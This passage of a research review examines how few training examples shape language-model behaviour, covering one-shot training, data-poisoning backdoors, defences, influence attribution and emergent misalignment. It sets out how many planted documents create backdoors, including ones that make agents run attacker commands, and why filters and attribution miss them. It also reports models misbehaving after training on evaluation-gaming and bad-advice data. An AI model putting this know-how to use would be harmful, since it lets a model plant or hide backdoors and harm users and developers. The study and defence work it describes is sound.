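One query reached 65.9% of the clusters by step 100 and 71.5% by step 300. Sixteen queries on different topics reached 98.9%, and training on them matched the full-data run. When students learned from several teachers at once, training on 16 queries for each area gave an average accuracy of 52.9%, compared with 52.8% for all the data.

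Two further experiments suggest that the variety of states matters. Training on 16 queries from different topics gave much higher coverage and accuracy than training on 16 from one topic. When the researchers trained on a fixed set of responses to one query, accuracy rose as the number of different responses increased from 1 to 64.

State coverage is only a rough measure of what a student can learn. Reaching a cluster once counts as much as reaching it thousands of times, and clusters where the student already agrees with the teacher count as much as those where it still has a lot to learn. A coverage of 71.5% therefore doesn't mean one query contains 71.5% of the useful training signal.

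Adding queries did not make learning faster. With 1, 4, 16 or all the queries, the students eliminated 78% to 84% of their remaining disagreement with the teacher between steps 30 and 300. Even with a fixed set of 64 responses, accuracy kept rising for about 200 steps. Fu and colleagues conclude that a run's speed is limited by how quickly the student absorbs the teacher's feedback.

The query did not need to contain a problem. Training with an empty user message, followed by a marker that opens the model's reasoning, ended within about a point of training with real maths problems. So did training with a large set of general conversations, only 0.17% of which concerned maths. Training failed when the prompt immediately closed the reasoning section, because the student then produced only short comments.

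On the same query, distillation improved accuracy more than twice as much as RLVR did over 1,000 steps, because the RLVR groups soon became unanimous. But distillation needs a teacher that is already good at the task. The teacher's feedback reflects its own training, so these experiments don't show that a student could learn the same skills from one query alone.

### Interchangeable problems and a single label

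For some models and tasks, one problem is enough for most of the gain, but this doesn't show that a model trained on the full dataset depends on that problem. Wang and colleagues do not report removing the algebra problem from the 1,209 problems and training on the rest. Removing it would probably change almost nothing, because the geometry problem alone produced nearly the full gain and many other problems would also correct the format.

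A wrong label does more harm when training uses only one problem, because no other problems can compensate for it. With all 1,209 problems, giving 60% of them random wrong labels lowered MATH500 accuracy by only 1.8 points, from 73.6% to 71.8%. With the algebra problem alone, changing the label from 12.7 to 4 lowered accuracy by 16.4 points.

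## How few planted examples can change a model

Random wrong labels do limited harm in a large dataset because correct labels outweigh them. Examples planted to poison a model can avoid being outweighed if they concern something that appears nowhere else in the data. Attackers usually aim to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

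*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. Researchers used to express the size of a poisoning attack as that percentage, which made larger models look safer because they train on more text. For example, an attacker would have to plant 260 million tokens to make up even 0.1% of a corpus of 260 billion.

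### About 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the two smallest sizes also on half and twice that amount in separate runs, so the datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and ran every combination with three random seeds. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the models to produce random text after a trigger phrase.

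The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250 or 500, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the size of each standard dataset gives their share.

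| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In the largest corpus, the 250 planted documents made up about one token in 620,000. Their effect varied somewhat with model size. In the curves Anthropic published with the study, they raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the other three. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes were nearly the same.

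The backdoor depends on the planted documents as a group. Removing 150 of the 250 would probably prevent it, since 100 were too few, but no single document is likely to be necessary. The 250 documents alone are also far from sufficient to train a language model. In both ways, they are like the 20 sentences that give a museum's founding date.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to show a planted behaviour more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted these results with the formula

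success rate = (2/n)^(0.9ᵏ)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for k shows that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five. Other formulas might fit the data as well, so the weak dependence on n is better supported than its exact form. The learning rate mattered much more. With 1,000 examples in total, reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

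### Why a fixed number might be enough

A few planted documents may be enough to change a model because clean data rarely contain the trigger and so provide little gradient against the planted behaviour. Suppose a phrase comes before random text in 250 poisoned documents and before ordinary text in 99,750 clean ones. The prediction with the lowest loss then gives random text a probability of 0.25% after the phrase. If no clean document contains the phrase, the planted documents supply all the text that follows it, so the best prediction is random text every time. Adding a billion more clean documents without the phrase doesn't change that.

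Some of Souly and colleagues' results bear on this, although they did not vary how often the trigger occurred in clean text. When they halved or doubled the clean data for a model of fixed size, the backdoor still appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents. They also inserted poisoned batches at three points in the training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the last after four times as much clean data as the first. The model learned the backdoor equally fast each time.

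In these comparisons, diluting the planted examples with extra clean data had little effect even when the model's size stayed the same. Larger models learn more from each example, which may well help offset dilution, but that can't explain the result at a fixed size.

The fine-tuning evidence is narrower than the hundredfold range of dataset sizes suggests. In one set of experiments, the planted behaviour was complying with harmful requests. The researchers enlarged the dataset with harmless instructions and kept the number of refusals equal to the number of poisoned examples. The added data therefore had little to do with harmful requests, and adding many more refusals might have changed the result.

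When all the poisoned examples came at the end of fine-tuning, it took more of them to change the model after 10,000 clean examples than after 1,000. This suggests that training on clean data first can make a model harder to poison, but Souly and colleagues had no good explanation for the result.

Theory partly supports the claim that a few planted examples can change a model. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) analyses simple classifiers and finds that a backdoor works best along directions in which the clean data vary little, because the clean data provide little signal there to counteract it. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives an exact solution for a model with a single artificial neuron. When a fraction π of one class is poisoned, the required trigger strength, meaning how far the trigger must shift the input, is proportional to π^(−1/2)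 if the neuron's features are fixed and to π^(−1/4) if it learns them. Reducing the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 therefore requires a trigger 10 times as strong in the first case but only about 3.2 times as strong in the second.

Seddik and Seddik propose this mechanism for the near-constant count, but it is only a partial explanation. In both cases, a trigger of fixed strength requires poisoning a fixed fraction of the data, so the number of poisoned examples still has to grow with the dataset. This may be because clean inputs in their model vary in every direction, including the trigger's, and so oppose the backdoor, whereas clean text doesn't oppose a trigger phrase that it never contains.

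### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

Adding clean data can even help planted examples take effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but their prompts shared a trigger. The model trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists from the unmodified model, without the trigger, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce this behavior.

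The proposed explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The task and the trigger always occur together, so the model can attribute the trait to either. Regularization favours the task, which is the larger feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the trigger as the feature that predicts it. In a simple regression version of this account, the fraction of the trait that the trigger brings out is

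L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent the pull towards the original model on the task and the trigger.

With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.73 with 20,000 closely matching clean examples, and 0.77 with 400,000. As clean data increase, L approaches 1/(1 + c/n_p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples and not on their fraction. Contrast with clean data is therefore another possible reason that a fixed number of poisoned examples could be enough. The formula also implies that this number has a minimum, since 100 poisoned examples could never raise L above about 0.06.

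The experiments broadly agree with this account. With 100,000 clean examples, the model needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the trait. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions had no effect. But the formula doesn't explain why a smaller model learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned examples without any clean data. Adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example.

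Clarke and colleagues also found the effect in an image classifier and with a harmful trait. A model fine-tuned only on examples of a model gaming its evaluation criteria, all under one system prompt, gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When those examples were mixed with similar clean ones, the rate was 15.7%. These experiments fine-tuned small models, so it is unclear how much this kind of contrast contributes in pre-training.

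### More harmful behaviours and later training

Producing random text is a simple behaviour that does little damage. Anthropic cautions that the number of planted examples needed may not stay nearly constant for larger models or for behaviours such as writing vulnerable code, which earlier work found harder to plant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour: running an attacker's command. They pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pre-training data and used clean data for the later stages of fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO.

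Poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training corpus created a backdoor that survived all of these stages. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The agents with 1.7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. With the other kind of trigger, the largest agent's rate was 10.5%. These rates look high because each prompt allowed 32 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a chance of 8% would be enough to produce the 92.7% rate.

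When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.0005%, the rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in single runs with the weaker trigger. The smaller share is 2,500 documents containing about 500,000 tokens, slightly more text than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. They kept the corpus the same size, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows. It does show that enough documents to produce one behaviour may have very little effect on another.

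Souly and colleagues got a different result when they tested how later training affected a planted backdoor that made models switch from English to German. Further pre-training on clean text weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Fine-tuning on German questions with English answers was far more effective, reducing the backdoor's success almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced it to below 30%. These examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and the agents' clean training may have contained little that did. That could explain the different results, but the two studies also differ in the models, the behaviours and the amount of poison.

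A backdoor that seems to have disappeared can return. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data for two stages of training, fine-tuning and then preference training. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in the fine-tuning data, or 90 of 24,500 examples overall, made models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data reduced this rate to nearly zero, but poisoning the preference data as well brought the backdoor back.

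The effect of combining poisoned stages depended on the training method. With DPO, poison in the preference data could work by itself, and poison in the earlier fine-tuning data reduced the amount needed. With PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a trained reward model, neither stage's poison had much effect alone, but together they succeeded in all but the smallest model. In those models, checking either stage by itself would have found almost nothing wrong. When a clean round of DPO came between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, however, the backdoor mostly stayed suppressed.

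A model can also learn planted preferences without fully acting on them. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a tenth of the DPO pairs were poisoned. After training, two models preferred the planted answer on 98.7% and 99.6% of those pairs, but they only partly showed this preference in the answers they wrote for new prompts. RLVR has no preference labels to corrupt, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 200 poisoned prompts were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of dataset size. The datasets tested ranged only from about 8,000 to 13,000 examples.

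Sets of poisoned examples of the same size can differ greatly in effect. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed in three fine-tuning settings. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples they planted. Tests that use random sets can therefore understate the risk, and a corpus with fewer than 250 poisoned documents is not necessarily safe.

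### What a defence has to detect

Anthropic argues that publicizing these results helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers have to commit to their documents first, and defenders can then examine both the data and the model. The main difficulty for attackers is getting any text into a training corpus. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer. Defenders, however, have to find a very small amount of text.

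A filter has to recognize the planted documents by their content. If documents average 1,680 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens contains about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean documents would flag about 1.5 million, or roughly 6,000 for every planted one. Discarding all the flagged documents may be acceptable, but there are too many for people to read.

The filter also has to catch a large enough fraction of the planted documents. If 100 surviving documents are harmless, as in the gibberish experiments, it must catch 60% of 250 planted documents, 90% of 1,000 or 99% of 10,000. Random text is relatively easy to recognize, but Hu and colleagues point out that their most effective documents were ordinary prose and gave a filter little to detect. In the number-list experiments, the planted trait did not appear in the text. Clarke and colleagues add that training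 a test model only on a suspect dataset can miss a backdoor that emerges only when that dataset is combined with clean data.

Deduplication looks for repeated text, so it works against an attacker who plants many copies of one document. The documents in both pre-training studies differed in most of their wording, so standard deduplication would probably have kept nearly all of them. A more sensitive search would have to find a short phrase shared by a few hundred otherwise different documents, but an ordinary corpus contains a vast number of such phrases.

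Developers can check provenance, meaning where each document came from and who could have changed it, without having to recognize the poison. But they need to know which sources an attacker could edit, and a trusted source may be one of them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used pre-training corpus. That is roughly 1,700 times the share of training data that the 250 poisoned documents made up in the largest experiment. Training only on sources that outsiders can't edit would be safer but would exclude much of the public web.

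The main advantage of further clean training is that defenders don't have to detect anything first. But it works best with examples that oppose the planted behaviour, so they have to guess what that behaviour might be. They also can't easily tell whether it has worked, because they usually don't know the trigger, which researchers use to measure a backdoor's decline. Normal scores on other tests don't show that a model is clean, since the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

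Data attribution can begin only after someone has seen the unwanted behaviour, because it needs an output to trace. It must then rank a few hundred documents above more than a hundred million others. A random sample of 5 million documents from the largest corpus would contain only about eight of the 250 planted documents, and each might score low once the model had learned the association well. Fine-tuning datasets are easier to trace because they are often small enough to score every example. But Muhamed and colleagues found that scores for individual examples miss joint effects, so deleting only the top-ranked examples may leave enough others to keep the backdoor working.

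Because no method can guarantee clean data, Hu and colleagues also recommend controls on the finished agent, such as limiting its permissions and checking risky commands before they run. These controls need to detect a harmful action, but they don't need to identify the trigger or the documents that planted it.

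## Measuring concentration in a training run

Unlike tracing a backdoor, measuring concentration doesn't require someone to have already noticed a behaviour. Researchers can compute shares from a run's own records, but testing sufficiency or dependence takes further training runs.

### Computing the shares

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose what to measure for each example. Selection counts show how often each example entered a batch, and they cost almost nothing to log. Gradient norms show how hard each example pushed on the parameters, but they require a separate gradient for every example. In GRPO, the absolute advantages come free with training. Estimated influence takes the most compute, and it is the only one of these measures that concerns a particular behaviour.
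2. Compute the effective number of examples and the top 1%'s share of the total.
3. Add together the values of near-duplicates, such as reworded copies of a problem, and compute both figures again. In reinforcement learning, also do this for all the rollouts from one prompt.
4. Repeat the calculation at regular intervals, both for single updates and for the running totals.

Two training runs can have the same top-1% share but very different effective numbers. Suppose that in both runs, the top 100 of 10,000 examples hold 30% of the weight and the other 9,900 share the rest equally. If the top 100 share their 30% equally, the effective number is about 1,050. If one of them holds 20% and the other 99 share 10% equally, the effective number is about 25.

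Near-duplicates hide concentration. Ten problems with 100 copies each have an effective number of 1,000 when every copy counts separately, and 10 after grouping.

Single updates and running totals can also lead to opposite conclusions about concentration. If a different example dominates each of 1,000 updates, the effective number is about 1 at every step but 1,000 over the whole run. If a run comes to depend on fewer examples late in training, the effective number for the run so far can still be high because of the early steps. For GRPO, Baroian and Berger tracked the number of prompts with uniform rewards and the average absolute advantage, which together show when a run is losing its training signal.

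### Why gradient size can mislead

Gradient norms don't measure direction, so they can miss concentration. Suppose 100 examples each have a gradient of norm 1. Ninety-eight of the gradients form opposite pairs that cancel exactly, and the other two point in the same direction, at right angles to all the pairs. Those two make up 2% of the sum of the norms but produce the whole net update. The effective number of examples computed from the norms is still 100, the same as if every example contributed equally.

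Removing any one of the 100 examples changes the summed gradient by a vector of length 1, so the size of the change doesn't distinguish the two examples that agree from the other 98. The difference appears only when a whole group is removed. Removing the two that agree leaves no update, while removing the other 98 leaves the sum unchanged.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, give a measure that detects this cancellation. For examples with gradients gᵢ, it can be written as

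coherence = ‖Σ gᵢ‖² / Σ ‖gᵢ‖²

They interpret the coherence as the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps. It equals the number of examples if all the gradients are identical, 1 if they are all at right angles, and 0.04 in the case above. The effective number computed from norms, (Σ ‖gᵢ‖)² / Σ ‖gᵢ‖², has the same denominator as the coherence. Dividing the coherence by the effective number gives the square of the fraction of total gradient length that remains after cancellation. Here that square is 0.0004, so 2% of the length remains.

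Coherence alone can't measure concentration, because it is about 1 both when one example dominates and when 100 examples have equal, perpendicular gradients. The effective number of examples is about 1 in the first case and about 100 in the second.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measured coherence on 50,000 ImageNet images while training a 50-layer network. Coherence began at about 1, rose to about 40 within the first few passes through the data, and returned to about 1 by the end. This means that late in training, an average image helped almost no other images. The measure averages over the whole network, so it can miss differences between layers. In another network, coherence was surprisingly high even on images of random noise.

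Cancellation also occurs in real training. Rosenfeld and Risteski found opposing groups of images, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky, that had much larger gradients than random images. In text, one such pair is passages where a colon is followed by "the" and passages where it is followed by a line break. A ranking by gradient size would put both groups at the top even when their gradients cancel.

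In reinforcement learning, an attribution method can appear to succeed just by picking out training steps with large gradients. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up, some early GRPO rollouts that contained the answer earned a bonus reward. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone found the rewarded rollouts at 4.2 to 4.5 times the rate expected by chance. On two of three seeds, this ranking matched or beat every attribution method that targeted the behaviour.

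This is because a GRPO step's gradient grows with the number of groups that have mixed rewards, and the bonus created mixed rewards. The ranking therefore found the steps where training happened, but it could not distinguish between rollouts within a step because they all shared one score.

Scoring each rollout separately gave unstable results. After a correction for response fluency, gradient direction separated rollouts with the behaviour from those without it on two of the three seeds. On a fresh sample of rollouts from one of those two models, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

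### Tests that require retraining

Only retraining can show whether a high share matters. The run counts below are per random seed, and all the tests can use the same additional run on the full data.

| Test | What it detects | Runs per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the effective number and the top 1%'s share | Share | None |
| Retrain without the top examples, and without a random set of equal size | Dependence | 2 |
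| Train on the top examples alone, and on a random set of equal size | Sufficiency | 2 |
| Rank the examples, split them into ten equal bins, and train on each bin and on a random set of equal size | Sufficiency at each rank, and whether the ranking is informative | 11 |

Nautiyal used a removal test in an earlier, closely matched setup to confirm that the bonus had worked. Removing the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the planted behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds, while removing the same number of random rollouts did not change it on any seed. This is clear evidence that the behaviour depended on the rewarded rollouts, although on one seed the model still showed it about 65% of the time without them, because the warm-up had already taught it.

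The random sets should match the top set in number of examples, total length and sources. Otherwise the test may only show that long documents matter more than short ones. Even a well-matched random set is a lenient comparison, since the most influential set will nearly always have more influence than a random one. The extreme-value test for regression addresses this problem, but no equivalent test for neural networks is as well developed.

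Matching the number of training steps is harder when training on a subset. With 100,000 examples in batches of 100, one pass through the full dataset takes 1,000 steps, while one pass through the top 1% takes ten. Ten steps would train the model too little, but 1,000 would repeat every example in the subset 100 times and could cause overfitting. Training a second model on a random subset of the same size, for the same number of steps, exposes both models to the same repetition. Testing both at several points during training shows whether either peaked early.

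The number of seeds needed depends on how much the results vary between runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two averages of R runs has a standard error of 0.5 × √(2/R). A true difference of 0.5 points is at least twice the standard error only when R is 8 or more. With 8 seeds, the removal test takes 24 full-length runs, including those on the full data, and the bin test takes 96 if every run has the same number of steps. Training each bin for a single pass takes much less compute, because the ten bins together then use only as much as one pass through the full data.

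The bins help interpret a high share. If models trained on each of the ten bins do about equally well, the examples are largely interchangeable for that behaviour, even if the top bin holds most of the estimated influence. If accuracy falls steadily from the first bin to the last, the ranking is informative throughout. The bin test cannot replace the removal test, because the model trained on the top bin could do best even if a model trained without that bin does as well as one trained on all the data.

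### When the model generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, a rollout affects the final model through its contribution to the parameter updates (the optimization effect) and through the data that later models generate (the sampling effect). Removing a rollout therefore changes the rollouts in every later round, whereas removing an example from a fixed dataset leaves the other examples unchanged.

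*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu et al., 2025) avoids this problem by studying one round at a time. PPO collects a buffer of rollouts, updates the model on it several times, then discards it, so the data are fixed within each round. The paper scores each record in the buffer by how well its gradient agrees with the gradient of a target that rises as better-than-average actions become more likely.

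In a test of the scores, removing the records with negative scores from a single round and repeating that round from the same starting model consistently improved performance in games and simulated control tasks. The most harmful records tended to have very inaccurate advantage estimates, often with the opposite sign to more accurate estimates from many fresh simulations.

Filtering every round this way matched ordinary PPO's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Random filtering did worse than no filtering, so the gain did not come just from using less data. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the influence of a group of records not being the sum of their individual influences. They also acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score describes a record's part in one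 update and doesn't estimate how the final model would differ without that record.

In *Influence-based Online Experience Selection for Effective RLHF*, Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to language models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. They discarded the lowest-scoring 15% of rollouts in each round and used only eight validation prompts to define the target. With PPO, GRPO and a third algorithm, training matched the ordinary method's best result in about 20% fewer steps.

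Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, score each PPO rollout by comparing its gradient with the gradient from a set of worked solutions that people prefer. They drop rollouts whose gradients point the opposite way and weight the rest in proportion to their scores. In tests of five models on maths, physics and everyday social reasoning, the improvement over the other training methods was statistically significant in 36 of 45 settings. A 1-billion-parameter model answered 46.1% of school maths problems correctly, up from 40.3% with PPO. Scoring took 0.12 seconds per rollout, or about a minute for a buffer of 512.

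Randomly dropping half of the rollouts did worse, and so did filtering without the weights. Among rollouts with correct answers, those with negative scores more often contained flawed reasoning. Part of the gain may still come from the worked solutions, which ordinary PPO does not use during reinforcement learning.

Weighting rollouts by their scores can also increase concentration. If one of 256 remaining rollouts scores 50 times as high as each of the others, it gets 16% of the weight, and the effective number falls from 256 to 34.

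Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a rollout's effects across several rounds. They begin with the small displacement Δ in the parameters that results from removing one sample from one update. Each update in a later round changes the displacement to

Δ_new = AΔ + BΔ₀

where Δ₀ is the displacement at the start of that round. The matrix A describes how the update itself shrinks or stretches the displacement, depending on the curvature of the loss. The matrix B describes how the displaced model would have sampled its data differently. Multiplying the final displacement by the target's gradient gives the estimated influence.

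Whether a sample appears harmful or helpful can depend on how many training rounds the measurement covers. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some samples that appeared harmful within their own round turned out to help after several more.

To validate the method, Liu and colleagues drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples each and retrained 32 times without each one. They did this for only two rounds of training, on two simulated walking tasks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.19 on one task and 0.22 on the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for gradient similarity. The method improves on gradient similarity but still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

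On those two tasks, leaving out the sampling effect made almost no difference. Leaving it out mattered more in a small grid game, where the researchers removed single samples and let the later data change. The full method's estimates had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual effects, compared with 0.46 without the sampling effect and 0.54 for gradient similarity. The two lower figures are too uncertain to rank against each other.

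Using the scores to filter data reduced the number of rollouts needed to match ordinary PPO by an average of 42.8% across six tasks. It saved no running time on two of them, because the method trains on each stretch of data twice.

These filtering results show that the scores can separate helpful rollouts from harmful ones on average. Finding the particular rollouts that taught a behaviour is harder, and Nautiyal found no reliable method for it. But the gradient of the trigger word alone agreed with the behaviour's gradient on all three seeds, so scoring individual words may work better than scoring whole responses.

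### Limiting concentration

Concentration needs a remedy mainly when a result depends on examples that are wrong or unrepresentative. One option is per-example gradient clipping, which caps each example's weight by multiplying its gradient g by min(1, C/‖g‖), so that no gradient is longer than C. In the earlier case of 1,000 examples, where one gradient was 100 times as long as each of the others, setting C to the length of the others raises the effective number of examples from 110 to 1,000.

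Ordinary clipping scales down the whole batch's gradient, so it doesn't change any example's share of it. It is also rarely triggered. In the language-model training run that *OPEN-1B* (2026) documents, it affected only 0.16% of steps once training had settled.

Per-example clipping takes more compute but doesn't have to slow learning. Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, found that it beat both ordinary clipping and no clipping on an image-classification task, even counting the extra time. In a small language model, they clipped each of the small batches that make up a larger one, which improved training with almost no extra compute. But too low a limit does slow learning. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), about a model for the SwiftKey phone keyboard, reports that limits below 0.001 harmed training.

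Clipping caps each example's gradient separately, so 50 copies of an example can together push the model 50 times as hard as the cap allows for one. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this with email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between 1 and 50 times in the fine-tuning data. They tried six repetition counts and recorded the lowest at which a model reproduced at least half of these details. Clipping raised that number from 10 to 50 in one model and from 10 to 20 in another. It stayed at 50 in a third model, and the fourth never reproduced half of the details, with or without clipping. Adding random noise to the clipped gradients prevented all reproduction at up to 50 repetitions, but it reduced task performance by an amount that varied between models.

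This delay protects secrets but is probably a drawback for rare facts. If clipping delays learning a phone number repeated 20 times, it may equally delay learning the museum's founding date, which appears in 20 sentences. Noor and colleagues did not test rare facts.

Replacing the average gradient with the median is a stronger remedy, but it is more likely to keep the model from learning rare knowledge. Chatterjee and Zielinski take the median separately for each parameter, which removes directions that only a few examples support. In their four-example illustration, the model learns the feature that all four share and ignores the features that appear in only one. When the four have nothing in common, the median is zero and the model learns nothing. The model would fail to learn the rare subpopulations in Feldman's theory for the same reason. If the examples that matter are correct but rare,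 collecting more independent examples of the same kind is safer than limiting the influence of the existing ones.

PPO and GRPO use a different kind of clipping, which limits how far an update can move a rollout's probability. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) tested whether this clipping explains why some prompts stay unlearned despite occasional correct rollouts. Clipping affected those prompts no more than others, and relaxing it did not help.

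Reinforcement learning can also use a larger or more varied pool of prompts, or limit how often each prompt is reused. Baroian and Berger, for example, waited several steps before reusing a prompt. But suitable new prompts may be scarce. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026) describes a video model that did not improve reproducibly with GRPO. Its developers suspect the prompt pool was the cause, because only about 25 videos were both similar to the test and new to the model. Prompts from other sources did not transfer.

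With a larger pool, each prompt also comes up less often for the same number of rollouts. That can slow the learning of rare actions, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that repeating problems gave their model more chances to succeed.

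## Inspecting the examples behind an unwanted behaviour

When a model misbehaves, its developers could trace the behaviour to the training examples most responsible for it, read them and correct them. If those examples are few, this takes far less work than reading the whole dataset. The argument for overseeing models in this way has four premises:

1. A small number of training examples drive the behaviour.
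2. An attribution method can find those examples.
3. A reviewer who reads them can see what is wrong with them.
4. Deleting or changing them removes the behaviour from the retrained model.

The first premise holds only if the examples are necessary for the behaviour, since otherwise the rest of the data would still produce it.

### Bad advice and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on sound versions of the same data has no comparable effect, so the extra training alone does not explain it. One proposed explanation is that the model already has an internal representation of a malicious character, and that strengthening it is an easy way to fit the bad examples.

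Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, 2026) tested whether some bad training examples influence a model more than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and repeated this with advice about cars and education. They then asked the model 44 questions, ten times each, on subjects from family quarrels to what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 9 for alignment with human values, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the answers were aligned.

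The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their estimated influence on misaligned answers. They then retrained without some of the examples, 12 times for each condition.

| Career-advice examples used | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 | about 45% |
| All except a random 20% | about 45% |
| All except the most influential 20% | about 40% |
| All except the least influential 20% | almost 55% |

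Deleting the 1,180 most influential bad examples removed only about an eighth of the misalignment that fine-tuning had added. The misalignment therefore depends only weakly on those examples, although some bad examples clearly have larger effects than others.

Training on a random 5% of the dataset, or 295 examples, misaligned the model slightly more than training on the full set did. The misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60% depending on which 5% the researchers chose. A single pass through 1% of the data, or 59 examples, had little effect. When the researchers repeated the examples in a 1% subset to match the number of updates in the full run, the most influential 1% produced most of the misalignment, while the least influential 1% produced very little.

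Influence also falls gradually along the ranking. When the researchers trained on each tenth of the data separately, the misalignment rate fell fairly steadily from about 20 points above that of a random tenth for the most influential tenth to about 20 points below it for the least influential. A list of examples to review from this dataset therefore has no natural cutoff. Part of the difference in misalignment comes from how well the model learned the bad advice itself. Training on the least influential 20% lowered the rate of bad answers to career questions from about 95% to just under 80%.

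### Behaviours without a small source

Unlike the bad-advice datasets, in which every example was bad, ordinary fine-tuning data are mixed, and an unwanted behaviour may have no obvious source in them. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an earlier version of OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 examples from the model's public training data. They studied seven behaviours that became more common, including refusing harmful requests, using bold text, arguing both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that an attribution method ranked highest, retrained the model and compared the result with random removal.

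Refusal was the only behaviour that clearly changed. About 0.2% of the documents contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but removing a targeted 10% of the documents did not make the model say it less often. Deleting the bold markers from the training documents did not reduce the model's use of bold text either, a result surprising enough that the experiment needs repeating.

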